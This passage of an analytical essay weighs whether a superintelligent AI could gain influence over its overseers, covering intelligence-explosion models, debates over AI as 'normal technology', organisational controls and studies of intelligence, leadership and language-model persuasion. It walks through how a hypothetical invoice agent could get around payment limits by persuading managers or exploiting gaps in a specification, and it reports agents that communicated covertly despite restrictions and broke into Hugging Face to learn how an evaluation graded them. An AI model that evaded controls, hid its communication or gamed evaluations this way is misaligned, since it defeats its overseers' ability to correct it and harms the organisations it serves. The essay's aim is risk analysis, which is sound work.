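In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) gives the most careful version of the argument for an intelligence explosion. He distinguishes AI of roughly human level from AI+, which is more intelligent than any human, and AI++, which is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He expects AI+ to follow soon after human-level AI, provided that people create human-level AI by a method they can extend. Programming is such a method because programmers can nearly always improve a program, whereas having children is not, because better parents do not reliably produce geniuses.

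To get from AI+ to AI++, Chalmers needs a *proportionality thesis*, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. In his example, a 10 per cent gain leads to a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. In favour of the thesis, he observes that Alan Turing was only somewhat more able as a designer than the average person, yet Turing designed the computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers.

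A simple equation shows how much depends on the thesis. Let *A* be an AI system's capability, with *A* = 1 for the best human experts, and suppose that the system does all the research on its own improvement:

d*A*/d*t* = *c*·*A*^*r*

The constant *c* sets the initial pace, and the exponent *r* determines how much progress speeds up as capability grows. If *r* = 1, a system that is twice as capable makes progress twice as fast, and if *r* is below 1, the speedup is smaller, so returns diminish. The solution is *A* = e^(*ct*) when *r* = 1, and otherwise *A* = (1 + (1 − *r*)*ct*)^(1/(1 − *r*)). The table uses *c* = 0.5 a year.

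| *r* | *A* after 4 years | *A* after 10 years | Years until *A* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.2 | 3.3 | about 1 million |
| 0 | 3 | 6 | 1,998 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 12.25 | 122 |
| 1 | 7.4 | 148 | 13.8 |
| 1.5 | infinite | – | 3.9 |

When *r* is above 1, capability becomes infinite in a finite time, in this case at year four. No real quantity does that, so the equation must stop being accurate before then. Thorstad mentions a 1960 model that predicted an infinite human population by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion.

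Bostrom's model of an explosion makes an even stronger assumption. A more intelligent system does more research, and each further gain also becomes easier in proportion to the intelligence already reached, so *r* equals 2. Bostrom supported this with Moore's law, assuming that roughly constant research effort had kept capability doubling. Thorstad answers that the effort was not constant, and that a 33-million-fold increase in the number of transistors on the best chips between 1972 and 2022 did not make computers 33 million times more intelligent.

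In this equation, diminishing returns rule out an explosion but don't set a ceiling on capability. If Thorstad is right and *r* is only 0.5, the system's growth slows from 56 per cent in the first year to 16 per cent in the tenth. After ten years it is still 12 times as capable as when it matched the experts, and it continues to improve. Even when *r* is −1, the system eventually passes any given level of capability.

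Returns can also shrink fast enough to create a ceiling. If gains of 10, 5 and 2.5 per cent go on halving for ever, they compound to only about 21 per cent. If the gains are instead 10, 5, 3.3 and 2.5 per cent, each being 10 divided by the generation number, the total grows without limit, although doubling the starting level takes about 620 generations. The two sequences begin alike, so it would be hard to tell from the first few gains which one a system was following. Chollet's simulated field also has a ceiling because he gave it a finite number of discoveries, and he noted that an infinite supply would change the result.

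A sceptic who relies on a ceiling also has to say where it is. Multiplying the right-hand side of the equation by (1 − *A*/*K*) adds a ceiling at *K*, the highest capability possible. With *r* = 1 and *K* = 2, the system reaches 1.99 after ten years. With *K* = 1,000, it reaches 129, close to the 148 it would reach with no ceiling. Falling research productivity and bottlenecks are reasons to expect a low *r* or a low *c*, but *K* can't be inferred from them.

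These values of *A* are only illustrations, because "12 times as capable as an expert" has no agreed meaning. Chalmers notes that the argument for an intelligence explosion can succeed on one scale of intelligence and fail on a logarithmic version of it. Some of the sceptics' evidence also depends on the choice of scale. Thorstad cites research by Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in several fields, including weather prediction and the Elo ratings of chess and Go programs. But under the chess rating formula, a steady rise in Elo can soon turn an even match into near-certain victory. An overseer cares about how often the system would get its way, and that could change quickly even if progress looks linear on another scale.

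### The pace of progress in 2025 and 2026

Recent progress has been fast. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) into a single Capabilities Index. The best score rose from 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Epoch put the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year. Sceptics who expected progress to have slowed by now were wrong. The index is much weaker evidence about whether progress has a ceiling, because growth well below a ceiling looks much like growth without one. Its units also have no fixed meaning, so a steady rise in the score does not show whether AI's underlying ability is growing linearly or exponentially.

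AI systems have also mastered some very hard tests within months. When Epoch released the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best score was about 5 per cent. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Scores also rose quickly on ARC-AGI-3, the latest in a series of puzzle tests that Chollet began. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best score of 0.5 per cent at its release in March 2026 and 62.7 per cent under its standard conditions in September.

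A system that gets a perfect score may be capable of more than the test can measure. The FrontierMath result still makes it hard to believe that AI will level off below expert humans in mathematics. ARC-AGI-3 can't provide similar evidence about AI's ceiling, because humans can solve all of it. Neither test measures the ability to influence people.

Fast progress also doesn't show that AI is causing it, because developers have spent more and more on computing power and staff. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs become inputs to later versions, from a *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI alone is enough to speed up progress, even if human labour, computing power and other outside inputs don't grow. AI has had feedback loops for a long time. Self-sustaining acceleration is much harder to detect while the outside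 inputs are also growing. In the equation, rising investment pushes up *c* every year, so we can infer little about *r* from the overall trend.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that full automation of AI research would not be enough for self-sustaining acceleration, and that writers who have assumed otherwise are mistaken. The equation describes fully automated research throughout, and percentage growth still slows whenever *r* is below 1.

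Developers can look for the effect of AI on their own research. In a September 2026 system card (a document describing a model's abilities and risks), Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration of progress caused by AI, which would mean two years of progress in one. This is evidence against a strong feedback loop so far, though it comes from a company assessing itself and doesn't rule out a smaller effect. It is not evidence of a ceiling, because progress could continue for decades with little help from AI, and that help could grow as the systems improve.

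### Where a ceiling might be

Physics must limit AI's intelligence at some point. Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom, that packing them more densely makes them overheat, and that a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. He takes these as reasons to expect slower growth, not as evidence of a limit near human intelligence. For the sake of argument, he grants that AI may come close to human intelligence. He disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He could be right, but a system could still become much smarter than its overseers over several decades.

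Thorstad argues that gradual progress would give people time to study AI and respond to it, and would make it harder for one system to get far ahead of all its rivals. His argument may therefore weaken premise 5, that people could not correct the result in time, more than it weakens premise 1.

Chalmers gives the main reason to doubt a ceiling near human level. He says it would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach the upper limit of intelligence just recently. Machines can also be larger and faster than brains. A sceptic could reply that greater intelligence is possible but that we have no way to reach it, because every small change to a system like ours makes it worse. Chalmers thinks this is unlikely, since there are many ways to vary a design, and designers can go straight to a very different one that evolution could never have reached in small steps. He does not claim to have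 ruled the obstacle out.

A ceiling near human level is more credible for particular tasks than for intelligence in general. Noughts and crosses has one, and unpredictability may limit how well anyone can foresee human affairs. *Headroom* is the gap between skilled human performance and the best performance a task allows. There could be enormous headroom in mathematics and very little in persuasion.

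Chalmers allows for a related problem, which he calls a correlation obstacle. If programming ability were self-amplifying, with better programmers creating still better ones, it would explode, but other abilities would follow only if they were suitably connected to it. He requires a fairly weak connection: for any level of the other ability, some level of programming ability must be high enough to guarantee it. Like Bostrom, he adds that the improving system would not need the other ability itself, as long as it could build a system that had it.

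Even this weak connection assumes that the other ability has no maximum, and persuasion may have one.

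## The case that social systems limit what intelligence can do

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, think that one important kind of persuasion has a maximum and that skilled people are already close to it. They said so in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They still consider it important, comparing it with electricity and the internet, and expect it to change society over several decades.

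Unlike Thorstad's, their argument doesn't depend on progress slowing down. They accept that AI's capabilities are likely to keep increasing indefinitely, but argue that this alone would not give AI power over anyone. They mainly dispute premises 2, 3 and 5: that superior intelligence brings superior influence, that this influence could sway the people in charge, and that nobody could correct the result in time.

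### Power and tools

Narayanan and Kapoor think power matters more than intelligence for judging what AI will do. As evidence, they note that people today have almost the same brains as their distant ancestors, yet can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Compared with people who had no technology, modern humans are in a sense already superintelligent.

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path to loss of control into two steps: more capable AI systems gain power, and people then lose control of them. Writers who fear superintelligence tend to doubt that anyone could prevent the first step, so they concentrate on giving AI the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on preventing the first step. The engineer's company, for example, would put less effort into training its AI system never to abuse write access to the logs, and more into keeping the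 system from getting that access. In the podcast episode *Beyond Superintelligence* (Singh and Kapoor, 2025), Kapoor argued that even a capable system has real-world power only if people and institutions make choices that give it some.

They also think that most comparisons between AI and humans leave out the humans' tools, and that AI is not more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people acting with the help of AI. Katja Grace, a researcher on the future of AI, gives the example of an AI system that makes pictures by itself. It would be much faster than an artist in 2015, but hardly faster than an artist in late 2022, who could use AI to make them.

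Narayanan and Kapoor allow an exception for tasks that depend on speed, such as chess, where a person working with a program can hardly do better than play the moves it recommends. They think few real-world tasks are like this. For those that are, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automated tools for the fast parts and leave people in overall control.

The exception may matter more than they suggest. If the engineer has a second AI system check every request and always follows its advice, she adds no protection. The company then depends on the second system being honest and able to keep up with the first. She adds protection only when she can test the advice, for example by opening the log herself to see whether the entry is corrupted. How often she can do that will vary by task, and may decline as the work gets harder to follow.

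The fullest reply to the essay is the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, also from 2025. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and quickly becomes superintelligent. The reply disputes the claim that intelligence is too poorly defined for anyone to speak of superintelligence, using an argument from a half-serious 2017 paper that "proved" no machine could be larger than a human. Size is also hard to define, and it isn't obvious whether a snake 40 feet long and 6 inches wide is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet clearly is. Similarly, nobody can settle whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew.

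This answers the complaint about definitions well. It doesn't settle the comparison with people who use AI, because a tree shrew has no adviser as intelligent as Mozart.

### The prediction about forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform" trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, such as the results of elections. They make this prediction particularly for people who work in teams, and above all for teams that have simple software to help them. They predict the same about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". They argue that both tasks have a high irreducible error, meaning error that nobody can avoid because the events are partly random, and that human performance is already near this limit.

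The second half of the prediction is therefore narrower than a claim about persuasion in general. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that researchers often test persuasion by asking people what they believe, which has no consequences for them, or by asking them to give a £20 bonus to charity, which many people would do anyway. In *Import AI 462*, Clark (2026) summarises experiments in which AI beat expert humans at changing views on policy and raising donations, but by that standard even these don't directly test the prediction about persuasion. The forecasting half is easier to test. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* reports that AI forecasters have come close to the best humans, and discusses whether they will level off there. *ai is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, predicts that both halves will turn out to be wrong.

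It is unclear whether the prediction about self-interest covers only people who know they are acting against their interests. If it does, it leaves out most deception. The engineer who grants access to the logs, for example, probably thinks she is helping herself, because she wants the urgent repair done. If the prediction also covers people who have the facts wrong, it is more relevant but less reassuring, because human fraudsters already talk people into emptying their bank accounts, and an AI system would only have to match them.

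Narayanan and Kapoor also say they are unsure how much to allow for minor human limitations, such as a persuader's limited patience. Doing so is reasonable in a contest of skill between humans and AI. But an overseer would face the system's full patience, including its ability to make two hundred honest requests before a dishonest one.

The AI Futures Project accepts that some error is irreducible but sees no reason to think humans have reached the limit. The best performer in a village of 100 people will usually lose to the best in a city of a million. An observer in 1980 would have taken professional pundits for the best possible forecasters, but the psychologist Philip Tetlock later identified "superforecasters" who did better, and teams with statistical tools did better still. The group concedes that forecasting may have little room left for improvement. But it doubts that people who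 had seen only their own village could have predicted anyone as persuasive as Ronald Reagan or Steve Jobs.

Narayanan and Kapoor replied to their critics in September 2025 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They think training and tools constantly improve human ability, and said their critics had treated it as fixed by biology. Irreducible error can also change, since better polls make elections easier to predict. They deny only that forecasting is like chess, where a huge amount of computation gives AI a decisive advantage. They think a trained team with fairly simple software can extract nearly all the useful information there is, and that further advances in AI would help that team too.

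On this reading, they are predicting a small gap between AI and well-equipped people, and both sides could keep improving. That is good enough for forecasting, because a government that wants a good forecast can employ the team. It is less adequate for persuasion, because better tools for human persuaders would keep them level with AI persuaders but would not help the engineer. She is the person being persuaded, so she needs tools for resisting persuasion.

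### An assistant for every overseer

LeCun thinks AI itself will supply those tools. In a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, he said that people will deal with the digital world through their own AI assistants. An assistant would act much like a spam filter, and a manipulative system would have to get past one as clever as itself. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about phishing, in which criminals send deceptive emails to steal passwords or money. They write that the best defences are email filters, browser protections and staff training, and that AI can strengthen all of these.

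Spam mostly comes from strangers, so a filter can be strict. But the engineer works with her AI system and needs to read its messages. Her assistant would have to pick out the few manipulative requests among hundreds of useful ones, and some of the manipulative ones might be entirely truthful but timed for when she is tired. The assistant could still help in simpler ways, such as checking the facts in each request or holding it until the next morning.

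For LeCun's argument to hold, the assistants must also be independent of the system they guard against. If a handful of developers make nearly all assistants, the engineer's assistant might be another copy of the model that is trying to persuade her. Even different models may have learned from much the same text and share blind spots.

Suppose three assistants check each message, and each misses 10 per cent of manipulative ones. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same manipulative message only 0.1 per cent of the time. Now suppose 5 per cent of manipulative messages exploit a flaw that all three share, and the assistants' other mistakes are still independent. Each still misses 10 per cent overall, but all three fail together about 5 per cent of the time, or 50 times as often. A system that discovered the flaw could exploit it in every message.

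A company could buy assistants from different developers, or use a simpler model to supervise a more capable one, as Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. The simpler model may be easier for people to test thoroughly and less likely to share the more capable model's flaws. But the more they differ in capability, the more likely the simpler model is to miss something.

The assistant itself would be in a better position to manipulate people than any outside system, because it would decide what information each person sees and explain it to them. LeCun's proposal would protect people from other AI systems only if they could trust their own assistants.

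### Whether AI could have a culture of its own

Grace argues that human-level intelligence achieves almost nothing by itself, and that human power comes more from shared knowledge than from individual intellect. She imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, a person of average intelligence in present-day America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can have drinks delivered from across the ocean. Bob owes his advantage to knowledge accumulated over many generations, and to institutions such as banks that help strangers cooperate.

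An AI system somewhat smarter than any person should therefore not be able to outdo a whole society. The Manhattan Project had John von Neumann, one of the most brilliant mathematicians of the century, and still needed about 100,000 people and several years to build the first atomic bomb. Grace adds that what people can do with society's knowledge depends on their position in society, including whether anyone employs, pays or listens to them. Humans could decline to give AI such a position. If AI systems work for human owners, most of their discoveries will also go to society rather than stay private.

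Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans took a related view in *Science* in 2025. They argued that large AI models are best understood as a cultural and social technology, like writing, markets or bureaucracies, that lets people use information others have accumulated. On this account, worrying that a model is smarter than its overseers makes as little sense as worrying that a market is smarter than its traders. Farrell does not find this entirely comforting. His essay *Understanding AI as a social technology*, in the newsletter Programmable Mutter, describes a future that is "not normal, but is not the Singularity as it is commonly portrayed".

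Describing AI as a social technology is less informative about AI *agents*, systems that carry out long series of actions with little supervision. An agent that sends emails and spends money can affect people in ways that a store of information can't, even if all its information came from human culture.

Grace's argument could also support the opposite view. If shared knowledge and cooperation make a species powerful, AI systems might become powerful by acquiring both. Grace guesses that AI would easily outdo humans at learning from the written record and at coordinating. One copy of a system could share all its discoveries with the others almost at once. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects that there could soon be billions of agents that are better than the best humans at almost everything. The right comparison for so many agents is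 a rival society rather than a single genius.

There is some evidence that AI agents can cooperate in ways nobody authorised. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026) mentions OpenAI agents that used an old wiki website to communicate with each other despite restrictions. In another incident, hundreds of agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. In each incident, the agents cooperated on a particular task, but they did not build a culture that accumulates knowledge over years. To do that, they would need to store what they learned somewhere that humans did not erase or control.

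AI societies would also have different weaknesses from human ones. Large human conspiracies tend to fail because somebody objects or talks, which might not happen among identical copies of a model. But a method that exposed one copy would probably expose the rest. Agents would also lack knowledge that isn't written down, such as how a particular office really makes its decisions, and could learn it only by working there.

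### How an AI agent might try to get a payment

Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's case rests on controls that organisations already use. Under the principle of *least privilege*, each person or program gets only the access that its task requires. *Fail-safes* put a system into a safe state when something goes wrong, and *circuit breakers* stop it when it crosses a set limit. Monitoring detects unusual behaviour, and audits check actions before or after they are taken. Narayanan and Kapoor also list financial controls among the existing safeguards against misaligned AI. They reject requiring a person to approve every action, because the person would soon approve actions without checking them or the company would lose out to less careful rivals.

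Suppose a company uses an AI agent to process its invoices, and the agent tries to get the company's bank to send £400,000 to an account the agent secretly controls. The table shows some checks the company and the bank might have.

| Check | What decides when the payment is due | How persuasion could still matter |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can draft payments but not release them | Software | An administrator could give it more access |
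| New payees can receive at most £10,000 per payment and £20,000 a day | Software | A manager could raise the limits |
| The first payment to a new account waits 24 hours | Software | A manager could waive the delay |
| A second employee approves each payment | The employee's judgement | The employee could believe a false explanation |
| A clerk phones the supplier on a number already on file | A fixed procedure, if the clerk follows it | The clerk could skip the call or use a number from the agent |
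| An auditor compares payments with deliveries each month | The auditor's judgement, after the fact | The auditor could accept forged delivery records |

The agent's eloquence makes no difference to the first three checks. Software blocks any payment over £10,000, whatever reason the agent gives. The agent could ask for 40 payments of £10,000 instead, but each would need its own approval, and the daily limit would spread them over 20 working days. The monthly audit would probably take place before the agent had all the money.

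However, a person set each limit, and usually someone can change it. The agent might therefore ignore the employee who approves payments and try to convince the manager who sets the limits, perhaps by pointing out, accurately, that the limits are delaying payments to honest suppliers. This would be harder in some ways, because requests to change a limit are rarer than invoices and attract more attention, and the company can require two people and a week's delay for any change. But if the agent succeeded once, it would not need to persuade anyone about the individual payments.

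The agent could also look for a fault in the software. Controls that leave nothing to judgement are safe from persuasion but can still be hacked, and AI may be able to surpass humans by far more at hacking than at persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. That would help with the payment limit, but the proof covers only the rules in the specification. If the specification omits a daily limit, all 40 payments could go through in one afternoon.

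Payments are unusually easy to control. Each has an exact amount and a recipient and leaves a record, and wrongly refusing one usually does little harm. Advice is harder to control because it has none of these features. The AI Futures Project mentions press reports that AI may have helped to determine American tariffs in 2025, which the government denied. A limit like the one on payments would not have caught a bad recommendation of that kind, because somebody would have had to judge whether it was bad.

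### Keeping the controls in place

The AI Futures Project agrees that controls are valuable while AI is close to human level, since they give people time to find better solutions, but it expects them to fail against anything much more capable. It quotes a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides attackers into Mossad (Israel's foreign intelligence agency) and everyone else. A good password is enough to stop everyone else, but Mossad will get your data whatever you do. The group adds that the CIA has excellent computer security and still has to worry that its own employees might be spies. The group would rather make sure that a superintelligent system has no wish to attack.

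The comparison with Mossad assumes that an AI would have similar resources or could get them, which is part of what is in dispute. Mossad is dangerous because it has money, agents, equipment and a state to protect it, as well as clever staff. Narayanan and Kapoor propose controls to keep AI from getting the equivalent, and they doubt that cleverness alone would be enough to get around them.

People may hand over the resources anyway. The AI Futures Project argues that the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads. It cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without their hospitals deciding to adopt it, and a survey in which 51 per cent of government employees used AI at least several times a week. It worries most about AI companies, governments and armed forces, which could give AI great influence even if most businesses adopt it slowly.

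Narayanan and Kapoor dispute what such figures mean. In AI as Normal Technology, they cite an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12 per cent of doctors said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 per cent a year earlier. Many of the other uses were mundane, such as transcribing notes. They add that malpractice law and professional codes discourage doctors from handing over their decisions. The figures on both sides are too old to show how doctors use AI now, and neither set shows how much access the systems had.

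Integration can weaken controls as well as add them. To be useful, the invoice agent needs access to the company's email, contracts and supplier records, which would also help it write a convincing lie. After a few years, the company may have no clerks left who can process invoices without it. Switching it off would then stop payments to every supplier, so a manager with doubts about the agent would have a strong reason to wait. Some researchers fear that passive loss of control could happen gradually in this way.

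Competition could also tempt companies to skip the controls. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that market forces will mostly prevent this, because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. Their main example is self-driving cars, where Waymo had a strong safety culture and did well, while its less careful rivals Cruise and Uber dropped out. But a crash is easy to trace to the company that made the car. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the market worked badly for social media, where the harm was hard to trace. Manipulation would often be hard to trace too. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) also point out that someone who wants to cause harm with AI does not have to wait for organisations to adopt it.

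They have since become less confident that AI can be easily controlled. In September 2025 they wrote that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". A year later, after the incidents at OpenAI and others at Anthropic, they wrote in AI as Normal Technology that control is "not a solved problem". They said they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had paid too little attention to the risks of developing and testing AI rather than deploying it widely.

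They still think that known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. They are also somewhat reassured that the agents were bad at hiding what they had done and became notorious while still far from causing serious harm. They think companies should be liable for what their agents do and should invest more in control, where they think extra money would be better spent than on alignment.

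OpenAI had not put the controls in place, so the incidents don't show how well those controls would work against a much more intelligent system. The incidents do show that an AI developer can fail to use precautions it knows about, and developers are the organisations most likely to face such a system first. Narayanan and Kapoor had also said, in a footnote to their 2025 guide, that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement.

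## Does more intelligence bring more influence?

Premise 2 is that superior intelligence includes or produces superior influence over people. Yudkowsky expects a superhuman mind to have overwhelming influence, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to do little better than a trained team. Nobody has a superintelligence to test, but psychologists have compared people's intelligence with how well they lead, and other researchers have measured whether language models become more persuasive as they get larger.

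### Intelligence and leadership among people

*Intelligence and leadership* (Judge, Colbert and Ilies, 2004) pooled 151 samples from 96 sources and found a correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and leadership, or 0.27 after correcting for the narrow range of intelligence in many samples. Even 0.27 is weak. If both qualities follow a bell curve, the more intelligent of two people picked at random would also be the better leader about 59 times in 100. The correlation was stronger when other people judged someone's intelligence than when a written test measured it, so part of the advantage may come from seeming intelligent.

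A strong relation that changes direction can also produce a weak correlation. In 1985 the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed four models of how intelligence affects a person's influence over a group. Simonton's *Abstracts 1-199*, a list of his publications, gives the models' predictions, and *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) explains the reasoning.

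The simplest model assumes that people follow the best problem-solver, so influence depends on the share of the group that a person outscores. On an IQ scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 16, someone at 116 outscores 84 per cent of people and someone at 132 outscores 98 per cent. Above about 120, extra intelligence adds very little influence because few people score higher.

Simonton then added that people have to understand the person they follow, and assumed that they can't do so if the gap is more than 16 points. A leader with an IQ of 108 can reach everyone between 92 and 108, who make up 38 per cent of the population. No other leader can reach more. His next model also subtracts everyone who scores higher than the leader, since they can find fault with the leader's ideas. If Φ(*z*) is the share of people who score below a leader *z* standard deviations above average,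 the leader's influence is:

Φ(*z*) − Φ(*z* − 1) − (1 − Φ(*z*))

Predicted influence is greatest when *z* = ½ + ln 2, or about 1.19, which corresponds to an IQ of 119. The most general model uses the group's average instead of the population's and predicts that the most influential member will score 8 to 20 points above the others.

The table applies these formulas to five leaders. The last column changes Simonton's assumption by supposing that the leader can make everyone understand.

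| Leader's IQ | Share who score lower (%) | Share who score lower and can follow (%) | Followers minus critics (points) | Followers minus critics if everyone understands (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 34 | −16 | 0 |
| 108 | 69 | 38 | 7 | 38 |
| 119 | 88 | 31 | 19 | 76 |
| 132 | 98 | 14 | 11 | 95 |
| 148 | 99.9 | 2 | 2 | 99.7 |

Antonakis and colleagues were the first to test the predicted curve directly. They studied 379 middle managers, mostly from multinational companies, and had complete data for 171, including scores on a 12-minute intelligence test. Subordinates, peers and supervisors rated the managers anonymously, with nearly eight raters per manager. The analysis controlled for personality, age, sex, company, country and year.

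Ratings rose steeply with intelligence at an IQ of about 106, levelled off at about 120 and were falling by 128. Simonton's theory had predicted a peak at 124 for these groups, and the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The curve appeared for eight of ten leadership styles that people associate with good leaders. The researchers had expected an inverted curve for the styles people associate with bad leaders, but they did not find one.

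The rise is better established than the fall. The managers had an average IQ of about 111 and a standard deviation of about 12, so if their scores followed a bell curve, only about 10 of the 171 scored well past the peak. The researchers also stress that they measured how leaders come across, so a manager whom colleagues find remote might still make better decisions.

The relation looks much stronger for heads of state. *Intellectual Brilliance and Presidential Performance* (Simonton, 2018) reports a correlation of 0.67 between the rated intelligence and leadership of 342 European monarchs, though the raters knew whom they were judging. For 39 American presidents, raters worked from descriptions without names, and "intellectual brilliance" correlated at 0.56 with experts' assessments of performance. This measure is broader than intelligence because it also covers curiosity, artistic interests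 and idealism.

However, Antonakis and colleagues cite research by Simonton in which the brightest presidents entered office with the narrowest margins of victory. The engineer deciding about the logs is more like a voter, who decides whether to give someone power, than a historian, who judges how a president used it. With so few presidents, this is only a hint, but it suggests that intelligence may help people use power more than it helps them get others to grant it.

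### An AI system that adjusts how it speaks

Simonton's explanation for the fall in influence depends on leaders not simplifying what they say. He assumed that simplifying would seem condescending to less intelligent listeners and unsophisticated to everyone else. A politician addressing a crowd has this problem because everyone hears the same speech, but an AI system can send the engineer one explanation and her manager another, and neither has to see the other's. Antonakis and colleagues accept that if a leader simplifies successfully, comprehension stops mattering and the simplest model applies again. Influence then flattens but never falls, as in the last column of the table.

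Some good reasons may be impossible to explain simply. If the system proposes changing the logs because of an obscure interaction between twelve programs, the engineer may have to either trust it or refuse. A dishonest system can persuade the engineer more easily because it can choose a simple explanation, such as "The entry is corrupted," whether or not it is true.

The critics in Simonton's model could matter more. No human overseer would be smarter than a superintelligent system, but another AI system might be able to find fault with its claims. An engineer with a capable and independent AI assistant would then have such a critic again. Very intelligent leaders may also lose influence because they seem unlike the people they lead, and an AI system is unlike people even when it speaks well.

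We can't learn much about larger gaps from any of this research. The managers' scores ran from about 82 to 146, and all of them were human. The models also count how many people a leader outscores but ignore by how much, so in a room of five-year-olds, an adult would get the same problem-solving score as a bright seven-year-old. With the limit on comprehension, the models would predict that the adult has no influence at all, although primary-school teachers clearly influence their pupils. The human studies therefore make it doubtful that influence rises in step with intelligence, but the fall in influence they found is a poor guide to a system that can adapt its explanations.

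### Larger models and single messages

Language models allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers can vary a model's size while keeping much else the same. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 24 models write 720 short messages on 10 American political issues. They then asked 25,982 American adults for their opinions. Some first read a message by a model, some first read one by a human researcher, and a control group read nothing.

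A message from a model of average size, with 37.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), shifted opinion by 5.77 percentage points. For a model with *N* billion parameters, the fitted curve was roughly:

shift = 5.77 + 1.26 ln(*N*/37.9)

Each doubling in model size therefore added about 0.9 points. Going from 10 billion to 20 billion parameters brought the same gain as going from 100 billion to 200 billion, which adds ten times as many parameters. Some models with 7 to 13 billion parameters were about as persuasive as the best commercial models of the time, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers assumed had at least 300 billion. No model's messages were significantly more persuasive than the human ones.

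A logarithmic curve never stops rising, but the researchers had a separate reason to expect a maximum. They scored each message on whether it was coherent, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side, and this score accounted for most of the larger models' advantage. The best models already had perfect scores for coherence and relevance, so making them larger could not improve those. The smallest models were unpersuasive largely because they failed to write a proper argument. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes a similar case in which a small model was worse than larger ones at changing how persuasively it wrote when told to.

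This is good evidence that models gain no further advantage from basic competence once they have it. It is weaker evidence that persuasion has a limit. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and a model has little room to show other skills in a message of about 200 words. It can't answer objections or find out what the reader cares about. Nobody had trained the models to persuade, either, and the researchers said such training might raise the limit.

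### Conversation, training and facts

The same lead researchers tested most of those possibilities in a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*. They had 19 models talk with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement, before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

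Some of the differences came from *post-training*, the further training a model receives after it has learned from a huge body of text. One method taught models to imitate successful conversations from earlier in the study. Another used a *reward model*, a second AI system that predicted how much each reply would change the participant's mind. At every turn, the persuading model produced at least 12 replies, and the participant saw the one predicted to change their mind most.

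| Change | Added shift (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a written message, GPT-4o | 2.94 |
| Conversation instead of a written message, GPT-4.5 | 3.60 |
| Ten times the training computation, all models | 1.59 |
| Ten times the training computation, models with identical post-training | 1.83 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | 3.50 |
| Reward model, openly available models | 2.32 |
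| Reward model, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Imitating successful conversations | 0.26 (could be chance) |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic instruction to persuade | 2.29 |
| Personalisation | 0.43 |

Larger models were more persuasive here too, most clearly among models that the researchers had post-trained in the same way. Among models post-trained by commercial developers, size brought no reliable gain. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, though both were thought to be much larger. Persuasiveness rose by 1.59 points for every tenfold increase in computation, so matching the improvement between the two versions of GPT-4o by size alone would take about 160 times as much computation.

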